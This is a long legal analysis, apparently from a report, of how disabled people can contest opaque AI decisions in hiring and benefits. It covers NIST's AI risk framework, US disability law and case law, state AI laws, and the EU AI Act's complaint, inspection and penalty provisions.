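The framework distinguishes transparency ("what happened"), explainability ("how") and interpretability ("why"). The deaf applicant gets transparency if she learns that software scored her recording, explainability if she learns how the tool turns a transcript into a score, and interpretability only if she learns that her score was low because the transcript was full of errors. NIST recommends adapting descriptions to differences between users, such as their role, knowledge and skill, but does not mention whether they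 can see or hear the description.

The framework's second part sets out 72 desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's online Playbook suggests actions for each outcome.

### What an employer would do under each function

Govern comes first because it covers the organisation's own rules. Under the framework, senior executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation should have policies on software from other companies. *Govern*, NIST's Playbook chapter on this function, also suggests ways for people to contest outcomes and to opt out. The insurer could therefore name a manager with the power to suspend the tool, require the vendor to disclose the tool's known limits, and offer every applicant an ordinary interview instead. The chapter also recommends that people working on AI collaborate with the staff who handle accessibility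 and accommodation, who would probably ask about captions straight away.

To map the tool, the insurer would identify its purpose and whom it could harm, then decide whether to go ahead. Under *Map*, NIST suggests documenting how developers measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as "hireability". The insurer would have to write down why speaking fluently on video should predict good claims assessment. It would also consider alternatives that do not use AI, such as a written exercise, which might well be a better test for a job done mostly in writing.

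The measure function is harder to carry out. NIST's *Measure* recommends breaking test results down by characteristics that include race, age and "ability", and looking for clusters of failures that averages hide. But the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, with limited exceptions such as voluntary questions for affirmative action programmes. The insurer could instead pay deaf people, people who stammer and people with other relevant disabilities to try the interview. If it still could not measure some risks, it would need to document them to follow the framework.

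Under the framework's "manage" function, the insurer would decide how to respond to the problems it had found. NIST lists four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. It also calls for appeals, a way to override or switch off the system, and communication with affected communities about errors.

An organisation can follow the framework by accepting a risk and still break the law. NIST advises organisations to stop using a system that is causing severe harm and to keep their risk tolerance in line with the law, but it acknowledges that using the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". If the insurer recorded that the tool misunderstands deaf applicants but kept using it, that record could be the deaf applicant's best evidence in court.

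### Where disability appears

The framework itself refers to disability or accessibility in three places. The table lists them, along with the main references in the Playbook and in NIST's July 2024 profile on generative AI.

| Place | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, section 3.7 | "may still be inaccessible to individuals with disabilities" | Why balanced predictions do not guarantee fairness |
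| Framework, Govern 3 | "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized" | Who takes part in managing risk |
| Framework, Appendix A | "experts in the field of diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" | Who helps to design systems |
| Playbook, Govern 1.1 | "difficulties interacting with AI systems due to disabilities or impairments" | Legal risk, especially in employment |
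| Playbook, Govern 3.1 | "accessibility and accommodation" | Which colleagues AI staff should work with |
| Playbook, Govern 4.2 | "those with disabilities" | Whose views an impact assessment may include |
| Playbook, Govern 5.1 | "people with disabilities" | Whose feedback to consider |
| Playbook, Map 1.3 | "inclusively designed, accessible and more equitable AI systems" | The business case |
| Playbook, Measure 2.2 | "ability" | How to break down test results |
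| Generative AI profile, Appendix A | "Accessibility and reasonable accommodations" | A list of topics for an organisation's policies |

Half of these passages are about which people to involve. None sets a technical standard, so an employer has to look elsewhere for rules on captions or screen readers. The Playbook comes closest, with a reading list that includes a World Wide Web Consortium page on evaluating web accessibility.

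The most useful passage for the deaf applicant is in Govern 1.1, which warns that design problems affecting disabled people may create legal risks in employment. It directs the insurer to the laws she can enforce.

The profile on generative AI adds little on accessibility. FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1*, a summary by an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists twelve categories of risk in the profile, including harmful bias but none about accessibility.

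Like the EU laws, the Playbook sometimes uses "accessible" in a looser sense. For example, it suggests that organisations document how "easily accessible and current" their information is for outsiders.

### What campaigners asked for

The first draft of the framework called for processes to ensure that organisations considered "diversity, equity, inclusion, accessibility" and cultural matters, according to a comparison chart that BSA, a software industry association, sent to NIST. In the final version, the fifth category under govern instead calls for "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", and the word "accessibility" appears in the category on the workforce. An accessible workplace may well lead to more accessible products, but the draft item was a more direct way to encourage them.

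The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT), a US initiative on disability and workplace technology, commented on NIST's related proposal on bias. PEAT wanted all AI tools to be equitable and accessible, including for disabled people. NIST clearly knew PEAT's work, because the Playbook's reading lists include PEAT's material on hiring law, formal policies, staff training, staffing and the business case for equitable AI. The framework itself includes much less of this material.

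The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) made broader demands in its comments on the second draft. It argued that affected communities should help make decisions, not merely be consulted. It wanted people to be able to opt out of algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct inaccurate information, contest decisions and obtain a remedy. It also warned that organisations can manipulate explanations, especially when they are explaining their own decisions, and asked for more guidance on whether to build an AI system at all.

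The final documents reflect several of these requests. The framework calls for organisations to establish processes for appealing outcomes and to consider viable alternatives to AI. The Playbook suggests opt-outs and ways to contest decisions. NIST may have already planned some of this, so it is hard to tell how much the ACLU achieved.

NIST's framework gives affected communities no power to decide. It describes them as a separate audience that "informs the primary audience", and organisations consult them on assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". In the example, the insurer decides how much risk to accept, and that decision determines whether it needs to consult deaf applicants.

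### The framework's status in late 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, still appears to be the current edition in early December 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, still lists this among the agency's tasks. According to a notice on its website, NIST will update the Playbook after revising the framework. The wording of Govern 3 was still on the website in July 2026, a year after the instruction.

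The plan has therefore not yet changed the disability text. Whether it will depends on how NIST interprets the instruction, which does not name accessibility or disability. The warning about inaccessible systems in section 3.7 could remain even if NIST followed the instruction exactly. Govern 3 and Appendix A are more vulnerable because they mention accessibility in the same phrase as diversity, equity and inclusion. An editor could keep only "accessibility" or delete the whole phrase. A presidential order of January 2025 set a precedent for deletion by ending federal programmes for "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" together.

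Removing these references could make some companies less likely to involve accessibility experts, but it would not change anyone's rights under disability law.

### The disability laws behind the framework

The four sets of rules that matter most for AI systems are two parts of the ADA of 1990 and two sections of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Where a disabled person can go |
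|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title I | Employers with at least 15 employees | Provide reasonable accommodation and avoid unjustified screen-out | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or a state agency, then court |
| ADA, Title II | State and local governments | Give disabled people equal access to services and communicate with them effectively | The Justice Department, or court |
| Section 504 | Federal agencies and organisations that receive federal funding | Do not discriminate in their programmes because of disability | The agency that provides the funding, or court |
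| Section 508 | Federal agencies | Buy, build and use accessible information technology | The agency concerned, and sometimes court |

Title I covers the insurer. If the deaf applicant asks for captions or a different kind of interview, the insurer must provide a reasonable accommodation unless this would cause undue hardship. If a test screens her out, the insurer must be able to show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A separate rule requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not an applicant's impaired hearing or speech, unless the job requires those abilities. Using a "communication" score based on a faulty transcript would probably violate that rule.

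The insurer cannot avoid these duties by blaming the vendor, because Title I also prohibits discrimination through contracts with other companies. The EEOC published guidance in 2022 on how the ADA applies to hiring software. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statute did not change.

Title I does not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. She usually has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 if a state or local agency enforces a similar law. She may not learn how the tool works until she sues and her lawyers can demand documents. For an employer of the insurer's size, compensatory and punitive damages together cannot exceed $200,000, but she can also recover lost pay.

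Federal agencies may now be less willing to take up cases about biased software. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Applicants can still bring their own cases after going to the EEOC, and the ADA's ban on screen-out is in the statute. But an applicant working alone will find it harder than an agency would to examine a vendor's software. NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), a paper by a federal advisory committee, argued that agencies enforcing civil rights laws such as the ADA needed the technical capacity to investigate AI.

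Under the Justice Department's regulations for Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, a county must communicate with disabled people as effectively as it does with others. It must also give primary consideration to the format a person requests, such as braille or an electronic file. A county that sends sighted benefit claimants readable refusal letters must therefore normally send a blind claimant one that she can read too. Article 86 of the AI Act does not clearly give a blind claimant in the EU the same right.

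The Justice Department also made a rule in 2024 requiring state and local governments' websites and apps to meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. In April 2026 it postponed the deadlines by a year, to April 2027 for governments serving at least 50,000 people and April 2028 for smaller ones.

Section 504 covers many of the same public bodies, as well as private hospitals and universities that receive federal funding. Section 508 does not bind private companies, but its standards incorporate version 2.0 of the same guidelines, so a vendor that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to make its interview tool accessible.

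### State laws that credit the framework

A state can give the framework some legal effect by protecting companies that follow it. Colorado was the first to try this in a broad AI law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including on the basis of disability. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent.

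The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with SB 26-189, a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk management programmes and the defence based on NIST's framework. Instead, it requires people to be told about automated systems that materially influence important decisions. After an adverse decision, people can get an explanation, correct inaccurate data and ask for human review.

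This exchange may benefit a rejected applicant. The old law gave companies a defence based on internal procedures she would never see, whereas an explanation could show her that the software had misheard her. The state attorney general enforces the new law, so the applicant would still need to bring her own claim under the ADA or Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, which includes disabled people. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence also covers violations the company discovers in other ways, such as through testing or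 feedback.

The Texas law is unlikely to help the deaf applicant. It requires intent, which a disparate impact does not prove on its own, and an insurer that buys a bad transcription tool probably does not intend to exclude deaf people. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Following NIST's profile is no defence to an ADA claim, and the ADA does not require intent for screen-out or a refusal to accommodate.

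The Texas defence refers to the latest version of the profile, so any change NIST makes to the profile automatically changes what the defence requires. If NIST removed the entry on accessibility and accommodation, a company could qualify for the defence without considering either. The practical loss would be small, because the entry is only one item in a long list.

Elsewhere the framework remains guidance. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (Data Science & Engineering Experts, 2026), reviewed in October 2026, notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule.

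### Two states that cut home care by formula

The clearest US rulings on opaque decisions about disabled people come from two cases about public benefits. Both began before NIST's framework existed and involved fairly simple formulas, which were opaque because the states did not explain them properly.

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities received care at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state set each person's budget with a formula. After it changed its method, many budgets fell sharply, and the state's notices did not adequately explain why. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, relying on Medicaid law and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before a state takes away a benefit.

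Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, but had to hand it over in the litigation. The plaintiffs' experts then found that the state had discarded much of its historical data because of errors and built the formula on what was left.

In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting people who had received inadequate notices. The following year, the trial judge ruled that the formula itself violated due process because it produced arbitrary results. He also criticised the state for giving people no written standards to consult and often no one to help them appeal. Such help matters for accessibility because a person with an intellectual disability may be unable to use even a well-written explanation alone.

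The court approved a settlement in January 2017. Idaho agreed to develop a new method, disclose how it calculated budgets and improve its notices and appeals. The new method took much longer than planned, and the court supervised the settlement for years.

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire, and each group received a fixed number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care a week although their condition had not improved.

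Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients challenged the system under Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to notify the public of new rules and allow comment. The state had published a proposed rule without properly disclosing that an algorithm would set people's hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm on the plaintiffs. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018, and the state later moved to a different assessment system.

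In *Ledgerwood*, the state had to tell the public about the method before adopting it, whereas in *K.W.* the state had to explain individual decisions and reveal the formula behind them. Public notice gives disability organisations a chance to find mistakes before anyone loses care. In Arkansas, lawyers and experts found errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes only after it was in use.

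In both cases, the plaintiffs won because the states had used unfair procedures, which was easier to prove than bias in a formula. They did not have to prove disability discrimination. But these arguments work only against public bodies. A private insurer does not owe applicants due process and does not have to consult the public before it buys an interview tool.

### Two challenges to hiring software

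Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California under the ADA and three other federal laws, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed the main claims to proceed on the basis that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly delegated screening out applicants to it. A disabled applicant rejected by many employers could therefore challenge the one vendor whose software they all used, instead of suing each employer separately.

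In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the case. This group covers only age claims, because disabled applicants may each experience a test differently. She later ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had enabled certain AI features, so that the plaintiffs could identify people who might join. The order did not require Workday to explain Mobley's rejections to him. Workday denies discriminating, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have decided whether its software discriminated.

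The second challenge closely resembles the insurer's case. In March 2025 the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman, known as D.K., who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human-generated captions for a HireVue interview and Intuit refused. Intuit then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening".

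The complaint, filed with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division, alleges violations of the ADA, federal law on race discrimination and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. Her lawyers argue that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak non-standard dialects. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI-based assessment in this interview.

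This dispute over basic facts shows how little a rejected applicant can find out. D.K. could see the questions and the feedback, but could not tell whether software had scored her answers. Filing a complaint did not entitle her to inspect the system, and agencies generally keep such complaints confidential. No decision on hers appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Her claim about captions may be easier to prove than her claim about the algorithm. She would need to show that she needed and asked for a reasonable accommodation and that Intuit refused it. She would not have to prove how the software worked, or even that it used AI.

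## Enforcing the EU duties against an opaque AI decision

Suppose a blind man in an EU member state applies for a disability benefit. The national benefits agency scores his claim with software it bought in 2025, and a caseworker refuses the claim. The agency posts the decision to his online account as a scanned image, which his screen reader cannot read. His sister reads it to him, but the only reason it gives is "criteria not met".

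He could not read the notice, he does not know why the agency refused him, and he suspects that the software gives lower scores to people like him. In December 2026 the AI Act does little about these problems, so he has to rely mostly on older laws.

He should appeal first, because only the agency or a court can give him the benefit. The authorities that enforce EU rules on AI can make a vendor fix its software, but they cannot decide his claim. If he misses the appeal deadline, he can argue that the appeal period never started because he could not read the notice. National rules on this differ, and he would be unwise to rely on it.

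### The unreadable notice

The Web Accessibility Directive gives him the quickest remedy for the scanned image. It requires every public body to publish an accessibility statement for its website, with a way for users to report barriers. The agency must reply adequately within a reasonable time. If it does not, he can use the national enforcement procedure, which the statement must link to.

Member states design that procedure themselves. The directive suggests an ombudsman as one possibility and does not require fines or compensation. Depending on the country, he might get a binding order or only a recommendation. He could still have a readable copy within weeks, but the only reason in it would be "criteria not met".

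The European Accessibility Act does not cover state benefits, but it would cover a bank that sent him a loan refusal he could not read. Its Article 29 requires member states to let consumers take a case to a court or an administrative body. Public bodies or associations with a legitimate interest must also be able to act for a consumer or support them. Penalties vary by member state. German law allows fines of up to €100,000, and an Irish court can impose a fine of up to €60,000, a prison sentence of up to 18 months, or both.

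The directive's requirements took effect in June 2025, and published judgments that apply them are still hard to find. In November 2025 two French disability associations, ApiDV and Droit Pluriel, took four supermarket chains to court over online shopping services that blind customers could not use properly.

A French ruling on residence permits suggests what a court could do about a benefits portal. On 5 May 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on ANEF, the website where foreign residents apply for these permits. The Connexion's *Residency cards* reports that the court told the state to correct malfunctions that were creating "abnormal" barriers and putting some people's legal rights at risk. The court also required the state to give applicants documents extending their rights while they waited.

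An association could use the ruling's reasoning to argue that a state that moves benefit decisions online must make sure blind claimants can read them, although the ruling did not concern disability or either accessibility directive.

### The missing reasons

Under the GDPR, the claimant can ask the agency for his data and, if the caseworker relied heavily on the score, for an explanation. The agency normally has a month to answer. If it ignores him or sends another unreadable file, he can complain to the national data protection authority.

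That authority can demand all the information it needs from the agency and order it to comply with his request. It must tell him about the progress or outcome of his complaint within three months. If it does not, or if he disagrees with its decision, he can take the authority to court. In two 2023 cases about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must review such decisions fully and not just check that the authority looked into the complaint.

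A non-profit organisation can bring the complaint for him. He can also claim compensation from the agency if a breach of the GDPR caused him damage, including distress, but he would have to prove it. In December 2026 this is probably his strongest route to an explanation, apart from the appeal.

### A complaint under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a disability organisation could complain in its own name, using what several claimants have told it.

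The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the claimant can't yet do much with it. The duties for high-risk systems do not bind the agency or its vendor, so failing to tell him about the score does not infringe the Act. In December 2026 he could complain about:

- a chatbot on the agency's website that does not identify itself as AI, or does so only in a picture
- a practice that Article 5 prohibits.

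Article 5 bans social scoring, which could matter for benefits. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from characteristics with no apparent connection to the benefit, such as behaviour on social media. A system that scores a disability claim on medical evidence and income is very different. To invoke the ban, the claimant would need some sign that the agency used unrelated data, but he was told only "criteria not met".

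He also may not know whether the software is an AI system. Noori advises disability organisations to check this first and to use equality or data protection law if the software is not AI. A program that only applies rules written by the agency's staff would probably fall outside the AI Act, even if it treated him badly.

The table compares his position now with his position once the high-risk duties cover the agency's software. The duties will cover the software it uses today from August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly.

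| What he wants | December 2026 | Once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| A notice he can read | Web Accessibility Directive | The same, and possibly Article 16(l) if the software produces the notice |
| To learn that software scored him | GDPR, in some cases | Article 26(11) of the AI Act as well |
| Reasons | GDPR in some cases, and national law | Article 86 of the AI Act as well |
| Someone to examine the software | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority and equality body as well |
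| The benefit | Appeal | Appeal |

Even then, a complaint under Article 85 will not entitle him to a particular outcome. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, and authorities handle them under their own procedures. Noori points out that the authority decides whether to investigate further. Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and gives him no right to see the result. National law may let him challenge an authority that does nothing, but Article 85 does not, which makes it considerably weaker than the GDPR's complaint procedure.

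He could strengthen his complaint by looking up the software in the EU's public database of high-risk systems, where public authorities will have to register their use of most Annex III systems. Article 71 requires the database to meet the applicable accessibility requirements, so a blind person should be able to search it.

### What the authority can inspect

An authority that takes up his case can get far more information than he can. Article 74(12) of the AI Act gives it full access to the vendor's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, where relevant and necessary for its work. The vendor may have to provide this access remotely. The authority can also demand documents from the benefits agency, because the Act extends the EU's general market surveillance rules to deployers such as the agency.

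Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request, and Article 74(13) sets two conditions:

1. The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as those on data, risk management and accuracy.
2. It has exhausted tests and checks based on the vendor's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

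The accessibility duty in Article 16(l) is in Section 3, so an authority could not use it to justify a request for source code. This should rarely matter, because an inspector can check whether a form works with a screen reader by trying it.

Testing the software is also often more useful for finding bias than reading its code. Suppose the claimant receives payments for personal care, and the software may be counting them as income. The authority could run 1,000 past claims from people with such payments twice, once with the payments and once without. If 150 claims fall below the pass mark only when the payments are included, the authority has found the problem.

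The general rules in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 also let authorities acquire products under a cover identity to inspect and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An authority could perhaps use this power on hiring software by submitting pairs of invented applications, identical except for a stated disability, to an online test. Testing a benefits agency this way would be harder, since a claim usually needs a real person's identity.

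Very little of what the authority finds will reach the claimant, because Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets, including source code, and other confidential information. It might discover why the software scored him badly and have the fault corrected, but still be unable to show him the documents he needs for his appeal. He will depend on the agency for an explanation under Article 86, which has no procedure of its own for handling trade secrets.

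The authority may also hear about the problem from the vendor. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the duties apply, a provider that establishes a link between its system and such an incident must report it, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The market surveillance authority must then tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Noori, drawing on the Commission's draft guidance, gives as examples a system that unfairly denies someone a loan and one that excludes qualified job candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. A system that wrongly refuses disabled claimants seems comparable. But a vendor that never compares disabled people's results with other people's may not notice anything to report.

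### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

If the authority thinks the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to first evaluate whether the software complies with the Act, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If the software does not comply, the authority orders the vendor or the agency to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if EU product law requires.

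That is very little time to retrain a model. The agency might have to stop scoring claims and let caseworkers decide them alone until the vendor has a solution. This could help future claimants quickly, but it would not reopen earlier refusals, because the Act requires corrective action for AI systems, not for decisions people have already made with them.

If the operator does not act in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate steps too. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

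Accessibility fits awkwardly into this last stage. Article 79(6) requires the notification to indicate whether the problem is one or more of four things:

- a practice banned by Article 5
- a high-risk system's failure to meet the requirements in Section 2
- shortcomings in official standards
- a breach of Article 50.

A breach of Article 16(l) is not one of the four listed grounds. An authority can still order a vendor to make its software accessible, because the evaluation covers "all the requirements and obligations" in the Act. But if the vendor refuses and the authority bans the software, the vendor could argue that legislators meant national bans to rest only on those four grounds.

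The argument is probably weak. Article 79(6) introduces the list with the words "in particular", and the notification must also describe the nature of the alleged breach, which could be of any provision in the Act. But another member state might object, which would slow the case. An authority could avoid the problem by showing that the vendor also failed to deal with a foreseeable risk of discrimination, in breach of Article 9, which is in Section 2.

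Article 82 of the AI Act covers software that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. After consulting the relevant rights body, the authority can require the operator to remove the risk. This power might be useful if a court adopted the narrow reading of Article 16(l), under which vendors of many inaccessible systems have no accessibility duty.

### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines. For most companies the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

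| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% |
| Providers' duties, including accessibility (Article 16) | €15 million or 3% |
| Deployers' duties, including telling people about the system (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% |
| Notices about AI (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
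| Failure to assess fundamental rights (Article 27) or explain a decision (Article 86) | None listed; national law decides |

A large vendor could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher, for inaccessible software. With a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million. Since the 2026 amendment, the lower limit has also applied to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for breaches of Article 5.

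The last row matters most to the claimant. If the agency refuses to explain its decision, it breaches Article 86, which Article 99 does not mention. Article 99(1) requires member states to have effective penalties for every infringement, so national law should set a penalty for this breach, but it could be much lower.

The agency might not be fined, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. In a country that exempts them, the vendor could pay a large fine because the software does not work with a screen reader, while the agency that used it on claimants without telling them would pay nothing. A reasonable argument for exempting public bodies is that fining a benefits agency moves public money from one budget to another and could leave less for claimants. An order to stop using the software would probably worry the agency more than a fine.

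Whoever pays, the claimant receives none of the money. The AI Act does not give people a right to compensation.

### When the AI Office takes over

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive competence over some AI systems. The Office supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions apply to regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to systems provided by police, by border authorities or, in connection with financial services, by financial institutions.

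The claimant could not easily tell who supervises the software that scored him. If a small vendor built it on another company's language model, the national authority does. If the model's developer also built and sold the scoring software, the AI Office supervises that company. In both cases the national authority supervises the benefits agency, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

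His single complaint might therefore need two authorities, one to examine why the software gave him a low score and another to examine why the agency did not tell him about it. The Act partly provides for this by allowing the AI Office to act on a complaint under Article 85, and a national authority with well-founded suspicions to ask the Office to look into a provider. The Office must respond to that request within four months, either by saying it will use its powers or by explaining why not.

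Once it has a case, the AI Office has stronger powers than the Act expressly gives national authorities. Under Article 75a it can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to explain the system, though the explanation goes to the AI Office and not to the claimant. It can also order the company to keep relevant data and documents, which could stop the company from deleting the records of a disputed score.

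Article 75c lets the AI Office fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A company that both built and used a system could therefore be fined up to this maximum for refusing an explanation under Article 86, whereas a company under national supervision would face whatever penalty national law sets. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income until a company complies.

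The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty. Publication may help claimants more than the fine does, because someone whose claim was scored by the same software could cite the decision in their own appeal.

National authorities may also need the AI Office's help when they supervise the vendor themselves. If an authority cannot finish its investigation because another company will not disclose information about the underlying model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

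### Equality bodies

A market surveillance authority may know a lot about product safety but little about disability discrimination. Article 77 of the AI Act also gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Noori expects these bodies to be key partners for disability organisations, but notes that they cannot order anyone to correct a system.

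Under the original Act, an equality body could request documentation directly. The 2026 amendment requires it to ask the market surveillance authority instead, which must grant access if the body needs the material for its work. Where necessary, the authority must obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

The new procedure covers "information" as well as documentation, and the equality body does not have to argue with a foreign vendor's lawyers. But the equality body has to wait for another authority, which may be busy or may see the request as criticism of its own work. It can still use any investigative powers it has under national law, and these may be quicker.

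If the documents do not show whether anyone has broken the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The authority must organise it within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The testing could be the most valuable part of Article 77 for the claimant. Staff who understand disability could design the tests, for example by comparing claims from people with physical impairments to claims from people whose conditions fluctuate.

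They will need to choose their measurements carefully. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that some measures of fairness are mathematically impossible to satisfy together. A vendor can pick the measure on which its software looks best. If the vendor reports that its scores are equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled claimants, the equality body should also ask whether the software wrongly refuses both groups equally often.

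Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but equality bodies probably cannot get much from it yet. It gives them access to material created or kept under the AI Act, and vendors of benefit-scoring software do not yet have to create any. Confidentiality will also limit its use later, because an equality body might learn that the software is biased without being free to give the claimant the evidence.

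### Which authorities exist and how ready they are

Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Those that acted chose very different arrangements:

- Spain set up a new agency for AI, AESIA, in 2023.
- Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency.
- Denmark gave the leading role to its Agency for Digital Government.
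- Ireland divided the work among 15 existing authorities.
- Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy.

A claimant may struggle to find the right authority in a country like Ireland, so each country must have a single point of contact for the AI Act, with published contact details. The Act also limits which authorities a country can choose for some uses of AI. For instance, a financial supervisor normally handles credit scoring by banks, and an independent data protection authority or a similar body handles AI used by the police. The Act sets no such rule for AI used in benefits decisions.

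Countries also had to list their fundamental rights bodies by November 2024. Ireland's list of nine includes its Human Rights and Equality Commission and its Ombudsman, either of which could help a disabled person who has been refused a benefit.

It is hard to judge from outside how ready these bodies are, although one reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that national authorities were appointed late. Article 70 requires each country to give its authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff. Countries report on this to the Commission, but the Act does not require them to publish the figures. The Commission must report on the authorities' resources by August 2028.

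The expertise that Article 70 requires could also leave a gap, because the list does not mention accessibility. It includes AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and existing standards and legal requirements. An authority could recruit experts in all of these areas and still have nobody who knows how to test software with a screen reader. Borrowing staff from the body that monitors public websites under the Web Accessibility Directive would help.

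### Proving discrimination in court

The claimant could also argue in court that the agency discriminated against him. Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as disability, and indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. As Meding explains, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means, while direct discrimination does not require intent. Software can therefore discriminate even if nobody at the agency or the vendor meant it to.

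His case is hard to prove because he cannot see how the software works. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1989, in *Danfoss* (109/88). Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements. Their union showed that the men in the grades concerned earned on average 6.85% more than the women. The Court held that when a pay system is completely opaque and women in a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

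This reasoning suits hiring software well. If a union could show that the warehouse firm's test rejected applicants with speech impairments twice as often as everyone else, and nobody could explain the scores, the firm should have to justify them. But an individual applicant rarely has such figures.

In *Meister* (C-415/10), Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer living in Germany, applied twice for a job for which she appeared to be qualified. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She asked to see the file of the person it had hired, so that she could show discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could take the company's refusal to disclose anything into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

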